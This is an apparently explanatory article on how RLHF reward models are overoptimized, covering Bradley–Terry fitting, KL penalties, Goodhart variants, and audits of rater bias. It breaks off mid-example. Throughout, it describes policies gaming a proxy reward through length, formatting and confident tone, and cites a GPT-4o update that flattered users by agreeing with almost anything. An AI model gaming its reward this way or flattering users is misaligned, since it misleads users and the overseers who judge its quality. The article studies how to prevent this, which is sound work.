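# Cleaner preference labels or weaker optimization: which better prevents style exploitation in models trained on human feedback

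## How rater preferences become a reward that a model can exploit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers is better. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters pairs of answers, fit a second model to the raters' choices, and train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

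The score used in training predicts which answers raters will pick, and raters respond to presentation as well as content. A model can therefore raise its score through length, headings or a confident tone without improving its answers. Developers can try to prevent this by making the preference labels reflect quality more closely, or by limiting how strongly training optimizes the imperfect score.

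### From one comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), shows two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a rule in bold type and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists.

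Suppose a hurried rater sees both answers. The long one does contain more advice, but the rater has no time to judge whether the additions are sound, and picks it because it looks thorough. The result is a preference label, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred, but not why. Some developers ask raters for a graded judgement, such as "much better" or "slightly better", but Lambert notes that they often reduce the grades to a plain win or loss before training.

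Developers fit the reward model to many thousands of such labels. It is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response, and this number is the proxy reward. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

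Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the labels. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. When the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. When they differ by 1, it predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88 percent.

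The difference in reward can also be calculated from how often raters prefer one kind of answer. If raters choose long, formatted answers over short ones in 70 percent of comparisons, and the reward model can detect no other difference between them, the best fit gives the long answers a reward advantage of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The advantage is the same whether raters chose the long answers because the content was better or because they read in a hurry.

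### From the reward to a changed model

In the last stage the language model itself changes. The model in training is the policy, and the version from which training starts is the reference policy. Most developers do not maximize the proxy reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this objective, x is the prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero when the two policies behave identically. The KL coefficient λ sets the penalty per nat, so a larger λ means weaker optimization. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its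 outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by −λ turns the maximization into a minimization of KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r]/λ. This quantity equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the distribution on the right-hand side.

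The best policy multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy by exp(reward/λ). In the sleep example, suppose the reference policy writes long, formatted answers 20 percent of the time, and their only advantage is the 0.85 computed above. The best policy then writes them 37 percent of the time with λ at 1 and 58 percent with λ at 0.5. With λ at 0.1, a 70–30 lean among raters leads it to write them more than 99.9 percent of the time.

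Going from 20 percent to nearly 100 percent also requires a KL divergence of only about 1.6 nats, because the reference policy already wrote such answers one time in five. These figures are idealized. A real training run may stop well short of the optimum, and values of λ do not carry over from one reward model to another because their scores are on different scales.

A developer can also optimize against the reward without changing the model's weights. In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger optimization. If the reward model scores every long answer above every short one, best-of-10 returns a long answer to the sleep question 89 percent of the time.

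Papers have commonly given the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, even though the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, so that the same response rarely appears twice among the n samples. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

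### The gold-reward experiment

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far true quality rises with the proxy reward. They trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with their judgments. Overoptimization is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

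Human judgements at every step of many training runs would cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained earlier on human labels, as the true reward and called it the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning or best-of-n. Since both the gold and proxy models can score any response at almost no cost, they could plot both rewards against KL divergence. As KL divergence increased, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

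Such charts allow comparisons within one optimization method but can mislead when used to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

The design has a further limit for studying style, because it defines quality as whatever the gold model favours. If the gold model inherited a preference for length from its own human labels, the experiment counts longer answers as better and does not detect the bias. The gap between the two curves shows how far the proxy departs from the gold model, which does not make the mistakes human raters make when they hurry. The gold model also reproduces human preferences imperfectly. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same design with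 an 8-billion-parameter gold model that agrees with held-out human labels 75.2 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from inconsistency among the raters, but the figure does not separate their errors from the model's.

### When style raises the score

Stylistic reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through surface features without a matching gain in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes it as feature-level exploitation and lists verbosity, formatting and politeness among the typical features. The definition has to include quality because a longer answer is sometimes better. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their largest model's lead over the human-written summaries shrank by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time.

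Results were much worse in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to open questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, the paper grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2 percent of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 percent on a set of synthetic dialogue preferences and 53 percent on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, 15 percent remained, so length still accounted for most of the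 gain.

The same team then trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. But length alone cannot explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 percent of comparisons, even though those answers were longer on average than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition and so pushed it towards fuller description.

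The bias towards length comes partly from the raters, but fitting the reward model can enlarge a bias as well as copy it. The preference data in these experiments favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

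Tone can work the same way as length. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users told it, and withdrew it within days. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, drawing on OpenAI's own account, reports that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other training signals. The update had done well in offline tests, and users in trials had preferred it. Only some expert testers had said it felt off.

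### The two remedies, and the pipeline in 2026

The argument for better labels is that they address the bias at its source. If raters do not favor longer responses, the reward model is less likely to learn to reward length, and developers can keep optimizing for other qualities. A limit on KL divergence restricts real improvements as well as stylistic changes, and the sleep example suggests that a model's style may change even under a fairly tight limit.

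The best argument for weaker optimization is that no reward model fits perfectly. In the gold-reward experiment, the labels contained no errors by the gold standard, but overoptimization still occurred. Limiting optimization also protects against features that nobody thought to look for. The weight each argument deserves depends on whether the error in the reward is random noise, a misleading correlation or a failure on unfamiliar responses.

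The biggest change to the pipeline since 2020 is who supplies the labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a capable language model costs under a cent. Model judges therefore supply many of the labels, though human data is still used and the mix behind the leading models is not public. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while model labels are less noisy but more biased. If so, switching to model judges replaces errors that partly cancel out with errors that training can amplify. Wang and colleagues describe the same risk: the reward picks up the judge's linguistic biases, and the policy can then learn to exploit them. Lambert's rule seems to understate the bias in human labels, given how strongly the reward model fitted to WebGPT's human labels tracked length.

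Preference training is now one stage among several. Developers increasingly use automatic correctness checks to train models on mathematics and code, leaving preference training for style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Most RLHF implementations still penalize KL divergence from a reference policy, according to Lambert, but Gao and colleagues had already set the penalty to zero in nearly all of their reinforcement learning runs.

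## Which kind of error the reward has

Reward models go wrong for different reasons, and a remedy that works against one kind of error can be useless or harmful against another. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. Three of them, regressional, extremal and causal, are relevant to style. The fourth, adversarial, requires an agent that games the measure to pursue its own goals, and Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do that.

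### Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure equals the true goal plus some noise. Choosing the cases with the highest measure selects partly for the goal and partly for favorable noise, so their true value falls short of the measured one. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others by chance, and best-of-n tends to return the overrated ones.

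In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The fitted relationship may have been a simplification that worked only within a limited range, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit.

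Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure directly. A measure and a goal that share a cause rise and fall together, but raising the measure in another way leaves the goal unchanged. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by editing the register, but the students won't have learned any more.

Manheim and Garrabrant associate regressional and extremal failures with selection, and causal failures with intervention. RLHF can involve both. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective is a form of selection, because it only reweights responses that the reference policy could already write. If the reward depended on length alone, this reweighting would leave answers of a given length as informative as before, and any link between length and quality would remain. But a real training run may not follow the exact solution. The policy can learn to pad its answers, which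 increases their length without the factors that used to cause it.

### What random noise costs

Gao and colleagues give regressional Goodhart a formula. Let X be the gold reward, Z independent noise, and X̂ = X + Z the proxy reward. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

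The fraction at the end is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from X̂, which is their covariance divided by the variance of X̂. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of X̂ is Var(X) + Var(Z). If the two variances are equal, half of any lead in proxy reward is, on average, a lead in gold reward. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward, and noise of this kind shrinks the gain from optimization without turning it into a loss.

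Suppose true quality X and reward error Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and a developer picks a response whose proxy reward is 2 standard deviations above average, which is about what best-of-27 achieves. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the response scores 2.83, and half of that, 1.41, is true quality. If the developer cuts Var(Z) to 0.25 and selects just as hard, the proxy's standard deviation falls to 1.12, but the share that is true quality rises to 80 percent, for a gain of 1.79. If the developer instead keeps Var(Z) at 1 and halves the selection to 1 standard deviation, the gain is 0.71. With a perfect proxy, selecting at 2 standard deviations would give a gain of 2.

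Reaching 1.79 with the noisy proxy would require selection at 2.53 standard deviations, or roughly best-of-106. In this example, cutting the noise variance to a quarter improves quality as much as drawing about four times as many samples per prompt, and weaker optimization only lowers quality.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The correction multiplies each response's lead by the fraction in the formula, which gives a calibrated estimate of its quality. But if the same fraction applies to every response, the ranking stays the same. The correction can change which response is chosen only when some of the reward model's scores are more reliable than others.

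In the gold-reward experiment, though, the gold reward eventually fell. The labels contained no random errors, so such errors cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved, and they expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible.

The assumption about noise can fail badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this idea to a KL penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential,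 a policy can imitate the reference policy almost all the time and very occasionally produce an enormously overrated response. Because such responses are rare, the KL divergence stays near zero, but their errors are large enough to keep the average reward high, and true quality does not improve. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising as the penalty loosens.

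Kwa and colleagues then looked at the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would greatly overrate. A policy that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.026 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Two small models are limited evidence, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Still, heavy tails seem unlikely to explain the fall in gold reward.

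Kwa and colleagues think the better explanation is that error and quality are not independent. The features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. The formula's independence assumption rules this out. Style is an obvious place for it to happen, since padding that raises a reward model's score also wastes the reader's time.

### Length as a causal or an extremal failure

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both of the other failures. In the extremal version, longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns that longer is always better. Training the policy then pushes length past the point where the pattern holds. They mention seeing policies in other experiments write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

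In the causal version, informativeness makes answers both longer and better. The reward model learns to reward length because it is easy to detect, and the policy writes longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, because some of the optimization increases a feature that doesn't raise the gold reward, while the rest still raises it.

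If longer responses are better up to a point, a developer can keep that benefit by stopping optimization before responses grow past it. If added length never helps, rewarding it isn't worthwhile at any stopping point, and stopping early also gives up improvements in other qualities.

Real data doesn't always fit either version neatly. On WebGPT, the policy that Singhal and colleagues trained with a reward for length beat the starting model, but picking the longest existing answer did not. Training for length seems to have produced fuller answers, even though length didn't indicate quality among existing ones. This pattern is the reverse of a causal failure.

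### From label faults to reward faults

Random label noise and stylistic label bias leave very different marks on the reward. Take random noise first, in its simplest form. Raters would choose response A over B with probability p, and then a fraction ε of all labels flips, whatever the responses contain. The recorded frequency becomes

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the response that won most comparisons still wins most of them, but by a smaller margin. With ε at 0.1, a 70 percent preference becomes 66 percent, 90 becomes 82, and 99 becomes 89. The corresponding reward differences of 0.85, 2.20 and 4.60 shrink to 0.66, 1.52 and 2.11. The recorded difference cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, however strong the raters' true preference is.

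Label flips also preserve the order of the scores under ideal conditions. Suppose raters compare responses from one common pool, labels are unlimited, and the reward model can give every response its own score. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the labels. Flips change an average win rate of w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which keeps the responses in the same order. Since a response's predicted win rate against the pool rises with its score, the scores keep their order.

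Actual reward models have less freedom, because the same parameters score every response. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) also shows that the logistic loss, which reward models use, does not always preserve order when the flip rate depends on the true label.

Random flips mainly increase the number of labels a developer needs. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which develops a reinforcement learning method based on comparisons alone, proves that independent flips at rate ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, while each label stays as variable as before. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the expected update halves, and a developer needs about four times as many labels for the same precision. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026),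 the scaling trend persisted after noise had changed a third of 300,000 labels, and in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward-model accuracy declined gradually and reached chance only when every label was random. When the number of labels is limited, the noise that has not averaged out remains in the scores as chance error, which is the Z in the regressional formula.

Flipping all labels with the same probability is a crude model of human error, since people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by making mistakes more likely when two responses have similar scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does something similar by dividing every score difference by a temperature. Doubling the temperature halves the differences, so a rater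 who labelled a pair correctly 90 percent of the time would then label it correctly 75 percent of the time.

Careless raters who add this sort of noise shrink the reward differences, which unintentionally weakens the optimization. The optimal policy depends only on reward divided by λ, so halving every reward difference has the same effect as doubling λ. Cleaning up the labels strengthens the optimization again, unless the developer also raises λ or rescales the reward.

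Stylistic bias behaves differently. Let q be the quality of a response and s the strength of some style, and suppose raters choose as though quality were q + bs, where b measures how far style sways them. They then prefer A to B with probability σ((q_A − q_B) + b(s_A − s_B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with q + bs as the score, so with unlimited labels the reward model learns q + bs. More labels from the same raters make the estimate of q + bs more precise but don't remove the bias.

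Not every systematic bias is harmful in this way. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* also covers raters who favour whichever response they see first. If the order of presentation is unrelated to the content, this habit adds variance but does not change the expected update. The policy cannot exploit the habit because nothing it writes affects the order, whereas it can add headings to please raters who like them.

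### How optimization amplifies a bias in the labels

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace one bias, sycophancy, from raters to the trained policy. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Their results on optimization hold for any feature that a response either has or lacks, including a long format or a confident tone.

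Let p₁ be the share of the reference policy's responses that have the feature and p₀ the share that lack it. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(reward/λ) within the two groups. Under the exact solution, the share of responses with the feature after training is

p₁m₁ / (p₁m₁ + p₀m₀)

The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The change is proportional to p₁p₀, so it is largest when the reference policy produces the two kinds of response about equally often, and zero when all or none of its responses have the feature. With weak optimization, the condition reduces to responses with the feature having a higher average reward than those without it.

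Optimization can amplify such a gap in the reward but cannot create it. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the labels. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and labels are unlimited, then across mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response.

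Average log-odds can favor correction even when a majority of raters' votes favor agreement. Suppose 80 percent of agreeing responses each beat a correction 65 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent are so absurd that they win only 5 percent of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 53 percent of comparisons, yet its average reward is 0.09 lower than that of correction. Very weak optimization would make the policy slightly less sycophantic. But exp(reward/λ) gives extra weight to the highest-reward responses, so the effect reverses once λ drops below about 10. With λ at 1, a policy that agreed half the time would agree 60 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that a majority preference can coexist with a negative reward gap, and that the direction of drift can flip as optimization gets stronger. A pilot run with a heavy KL penalty can therefore be a misleading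 guide to the effect of a lighter one.

Their experiments used factual questions with a mistaken hint or an unjustified challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the small one. As n grew, best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

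The experiments support the link from reward to behaviour more than the link from raters to reward, because they start with finished reward models and do not examine the labels used to train them. Part of the reward gap may also come from an encouraging tone, since Shapira and colleagues used different system instructions to obtain the two sets of responses and did not control for length or warmth.

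The claim that the labels are the source of the error holds for a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. In practice, fitting the reward model can enlarge a bias in the labels, as it did on WebGPT, or add new errors, as it did in the gold-reward experiment.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy that is neither relabelling nor restraint. They subtract a penalty from the reward of any response with the unwanted feature:

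penalty = max(0, λ · log(m₁/m₀))

The penalty is just large enough to keep the feature from becoming more common than it was in the reference policy. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. In the sleep example, where long answers have an unearned advantage of 0.85, the penalty is 0.85 at every λ.

They derived this correction but did not test it, and it requires a reliable detector for the feature, which becomes another proxy that training can exploit. The correction is also better suited to sycophancy than to length. Nobody wants more agreement with false beliefs, but some questions need longer answers, and a rule that holds the share of long answers fixed would block those too.

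### A worked example of stylistic bias

A toy model with illustrative numbers shows how label bias and optimization strength interact. Under the reference policy, q and s are independent standard normal variables. The raters' bias makes the proxy reward q + bs. The true value of a response is q − s², so style does little harm in ordinary amounts but a lot in extreme ones. The strength of optimization is t = 1/λ.

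The exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(t(q + bs)). Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(tq) moves its mean from 0 to t and leaves the variance at 1. Average quality therefore rises to t, and average style rises to bt. The average of s² goes from 1 to 1 + b²t², so the gain in true value is

gain = t − b²t²

The gain peaks at t = 1/(2b²), where it equals 1/(4b²), and it is back to zero at t = 1/b².

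| Strength t | λ | Gain with b = 0.5 | Gain with b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.125 | −8 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | −48 | 0 |

With b at 0.5, a developer who stops at t = 2 gains 1, the most that any stopping point can give. One who continues to t = 8 loses 8, even though the proxy reward has risen by 10. Halving the bias raises the best attainable gain to 4 and moves it to t = 8, the same optimization strength that previously led to the loss.

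At that new peak, average style is 2 standard deviations above its starting level, compared with 1 at the old peak. The answers are better overall but also more stylized, because the developer has used the cleaner reward to optimize harder. A developer who also wants less style exploitation would have to stop optimizing sooner.

The toy model also shows that cleaning the wrong fault can make the policy worse. Suppose b is 0.5, λ is 0.25, and careless raters have halved every reward difference. The effective strength is then 2 rather than 4, and the gain is 1. If the developer removes the carelessness but not the bias, the labels become more consistent, but the effective strength returns to 4 and the gain disappears. Raising λ to 0.5 would restore the gain.

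Weaker optimization helps in the original example because style is assumed to do harm only in excess, so the benefit of optimization comes at once while the harm from style builds up slowly. If style made no difference to true value, the gain would be t, with no peak. The bias would only waste part of the KL divergence. For the same divergence, a bias of 0.5 would reduce the gain by about 11 percent. This is the causal failure that looks like noise, except that more labels would not reduce it. If style instead did steady harm, so that true value was q − s, the gain would be (1 − b)t. A bias of 0.5 would halve the benefit at every strength, and stopping early would not help.

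### Does each remedy match one kind of error?

Better labels fix regressional error when the noise is independent and light-tailed. In that case, better or more numerous labels raise the gain at any level of selection, while weaker selection gives up real quality. This does not show that weaker optimization fixes extremal error.

Weaker optimization is the better choice when the reward fails on responses unlike any that raters have compared. Another hundred thousand labels on ordinary answers would reveal little about how a reward model scores a 3,000-word reply to a simple question. A KL penalty makes such replies rare, which helps because failures on extreme responses are hard to foresee.

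Even here, though, labels can help if raters see the right responses. Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the policy's own outputs during training and refit the reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would do if their fitted trends held in every round. The final gold reward would rise with the logarithm of the number of rounds. All of the improvement would come from the part they attribute mainly to extremal failure, and the regressional part would stay the same, which is the opposite of the rule.

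Stylistic bias fits the rule even less well. The error comes from the labels, but collecting more of the same labels does not remove it. Labels from raters who are less swayed by style do help. The damage can also look just like an extremal failure, because in the toy model true value rises, peaks and falls while the proxy keeps climbing. A developer who saw that curve might tighten the KL penalty, see the decline stop, and conclude that this was the right fix. With b at 0.5, that would give a gain of 1, whereas halving the bias would have made a gain of 4 possible.

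The gold-reward experiment cannot show how common this situation is because it leaves out the mistakes that human raters make, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Its results support weaker optimization only as a protection against errors from an imperfectly fitted reward model.

Optimization still needs to be limited after the labels improve. In the toy model, any bias above zero eventually brings the gain back down, and at t = 16 the gain is gone even with the halved bias. Halving the bias quadruples the amount of optimization that is safe, so a developer needs to estimate b before deciding how far to optimize.

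## Measuring random error and stylistic bias in preference labels

The choice between better labels and weaker optimization depends on how often raters err by chance in the developer's existing labels and how far style sways them (b in the toy model). An audit can estimate both from a sample of a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. The developer has several raters relabel the sample, compares the labels with careful expert judgements, regresses the raters' choices on style with quality held fixed, and tests pairs of responses that differ only in style. Stopping after the relabelling is risky because a strongly biased dataset can then look cleaner than one with only random error.

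### Relabelling with several raters

The developer draws comparisons at random and gives each to at least two new raters, who do not see the original label. Suppose each rater errs with probability ε whatever the responses contain, and the errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for the error rate gives ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 82 percent implies that each rater errs 10 percent of the time, and agreement of 62.5 percent implies 25 percent.

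The formula underestimates error when raters make the same mistakes. If every rater picks the longer response, they agree on every pair, and the formula gives an error rate of zero.

Adding raters also doesn't remove a milder shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suppose that a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose probability of preferring some kind of response has shifted by δ. The average preference then shifts by fδ. For illustration, if f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives the favoured response a reward advantage of 0.12. With λ at 0.1, that advantage multiplies the response's odds by 3.3. The paper proposes stressful working conditions as a cause and explains how to test for them, but it has no direct evidence that they have biased any real dataset.

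Shared habits also make an audit less precise than it would be with the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of n, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The three-point shift would be nearly two standard errors with 1,000 independent raters but less than half of one with 48. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters. A cautious developer would recruit the second set of raters from another vendor.

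Raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored model responses. In PRISM, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. In PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these gaps may be justified, since the prompts were similar but not identical. Showing a rater the same comparison again some days later rules out differences between prompts as an explanation.

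### Expert judgements and the regression on style

Next, experts judge the same pairs without a time limit. They check claims against sources, run any code, and score each response for quality before choosing between them. The developer can then calculate the raters' error rate separately for pairs in which the better response is longer and pairs in which the worse response is longer. Random errors are about equally common in both groups.

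Experts can share the raters' weaknesses, so they need to verify facts as well as read carefully. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an early experiment that varied how assertive and complex model outputs were. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors, a more specific task than picking a favourite. Overall preference scores captured many kinds of error but under-represented factual mistakes and inconsistency.

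A regression then estimates how much each style feature affects the choice:

log-odds of choosing A = α(q_A − q_B) + β₁(length_A − length_B) + β₂(formatting_A − formatting_B) + β₃(tone_A − tone_B)

Here q is the expert quality score. Each β measures how strongly one feature shifts preferences between responses of equal quality. Dividing it by α gives b in the toy model, in the developer's chosen units for quality and style. Some features are easy to count, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. Tone needs a separate rating or a classifier. Long responses also tend to have more formatting, so the regression may estimate the combined effect of length and formatting well but divide it poorly between them.

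If quality is left out, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of any useful content in the longer responses. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, addresses this with style control, which its operators described in August 2024. The method estimates each model's strength together with the effects of length and formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that controlling for length substantially reorders the model rankings.

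However, style control adjusts for a model's average quality, not the quality of each answer. If a model's longer answers tend to be better, the length coefficient still partly reflects quality. Adjusting for expert scores of individual answers reduces this problem, but errors in those scores leave some of it in place.

### Pairs that differ only in style

The last step holds the content constant, so the developer doesn't need to estimate quality. The developer rewrites a response to be longer, more heavily formatted or more confident, then asks raters to choose between the two versions. If they pick the styled version much more than half the time, the style has influenced them, although some of the effect may be legitimate, since a list can be easier to read.

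Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

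Content is hard to hold constant. In a sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommended duration and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so a rater could reasonably prefer it for the extra information.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because an answer can stay correct at any length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models this way, using verbose correct answers that averaged 477 words. The test requires only that a reward model not reward length when answers are equally correct. An older reward model rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalized it. An auditor therefore has to measure the direction of the bias as well as its size.

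Giving the same pairs to both the raters and the reward model shows whether the reward model's training has amplified the bias in the labels. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that tests a reward model with paired probes for length, confidence and formatting, and reports each effect as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. The built-in probe sets are small, and Nadaf recommends that users supply their own.

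### Two label sets with the same error rate

Suppose experts have judged a sample of response pairs, and the better response is the longer one in half of them. One group of raters errs 25 percent of the time on every pair. A second group errs 5 percent of the time when the better response is longer and 45 percent of the time when it is shorter, which also averages 25 percent. Within each kind of pair, raters err independently.

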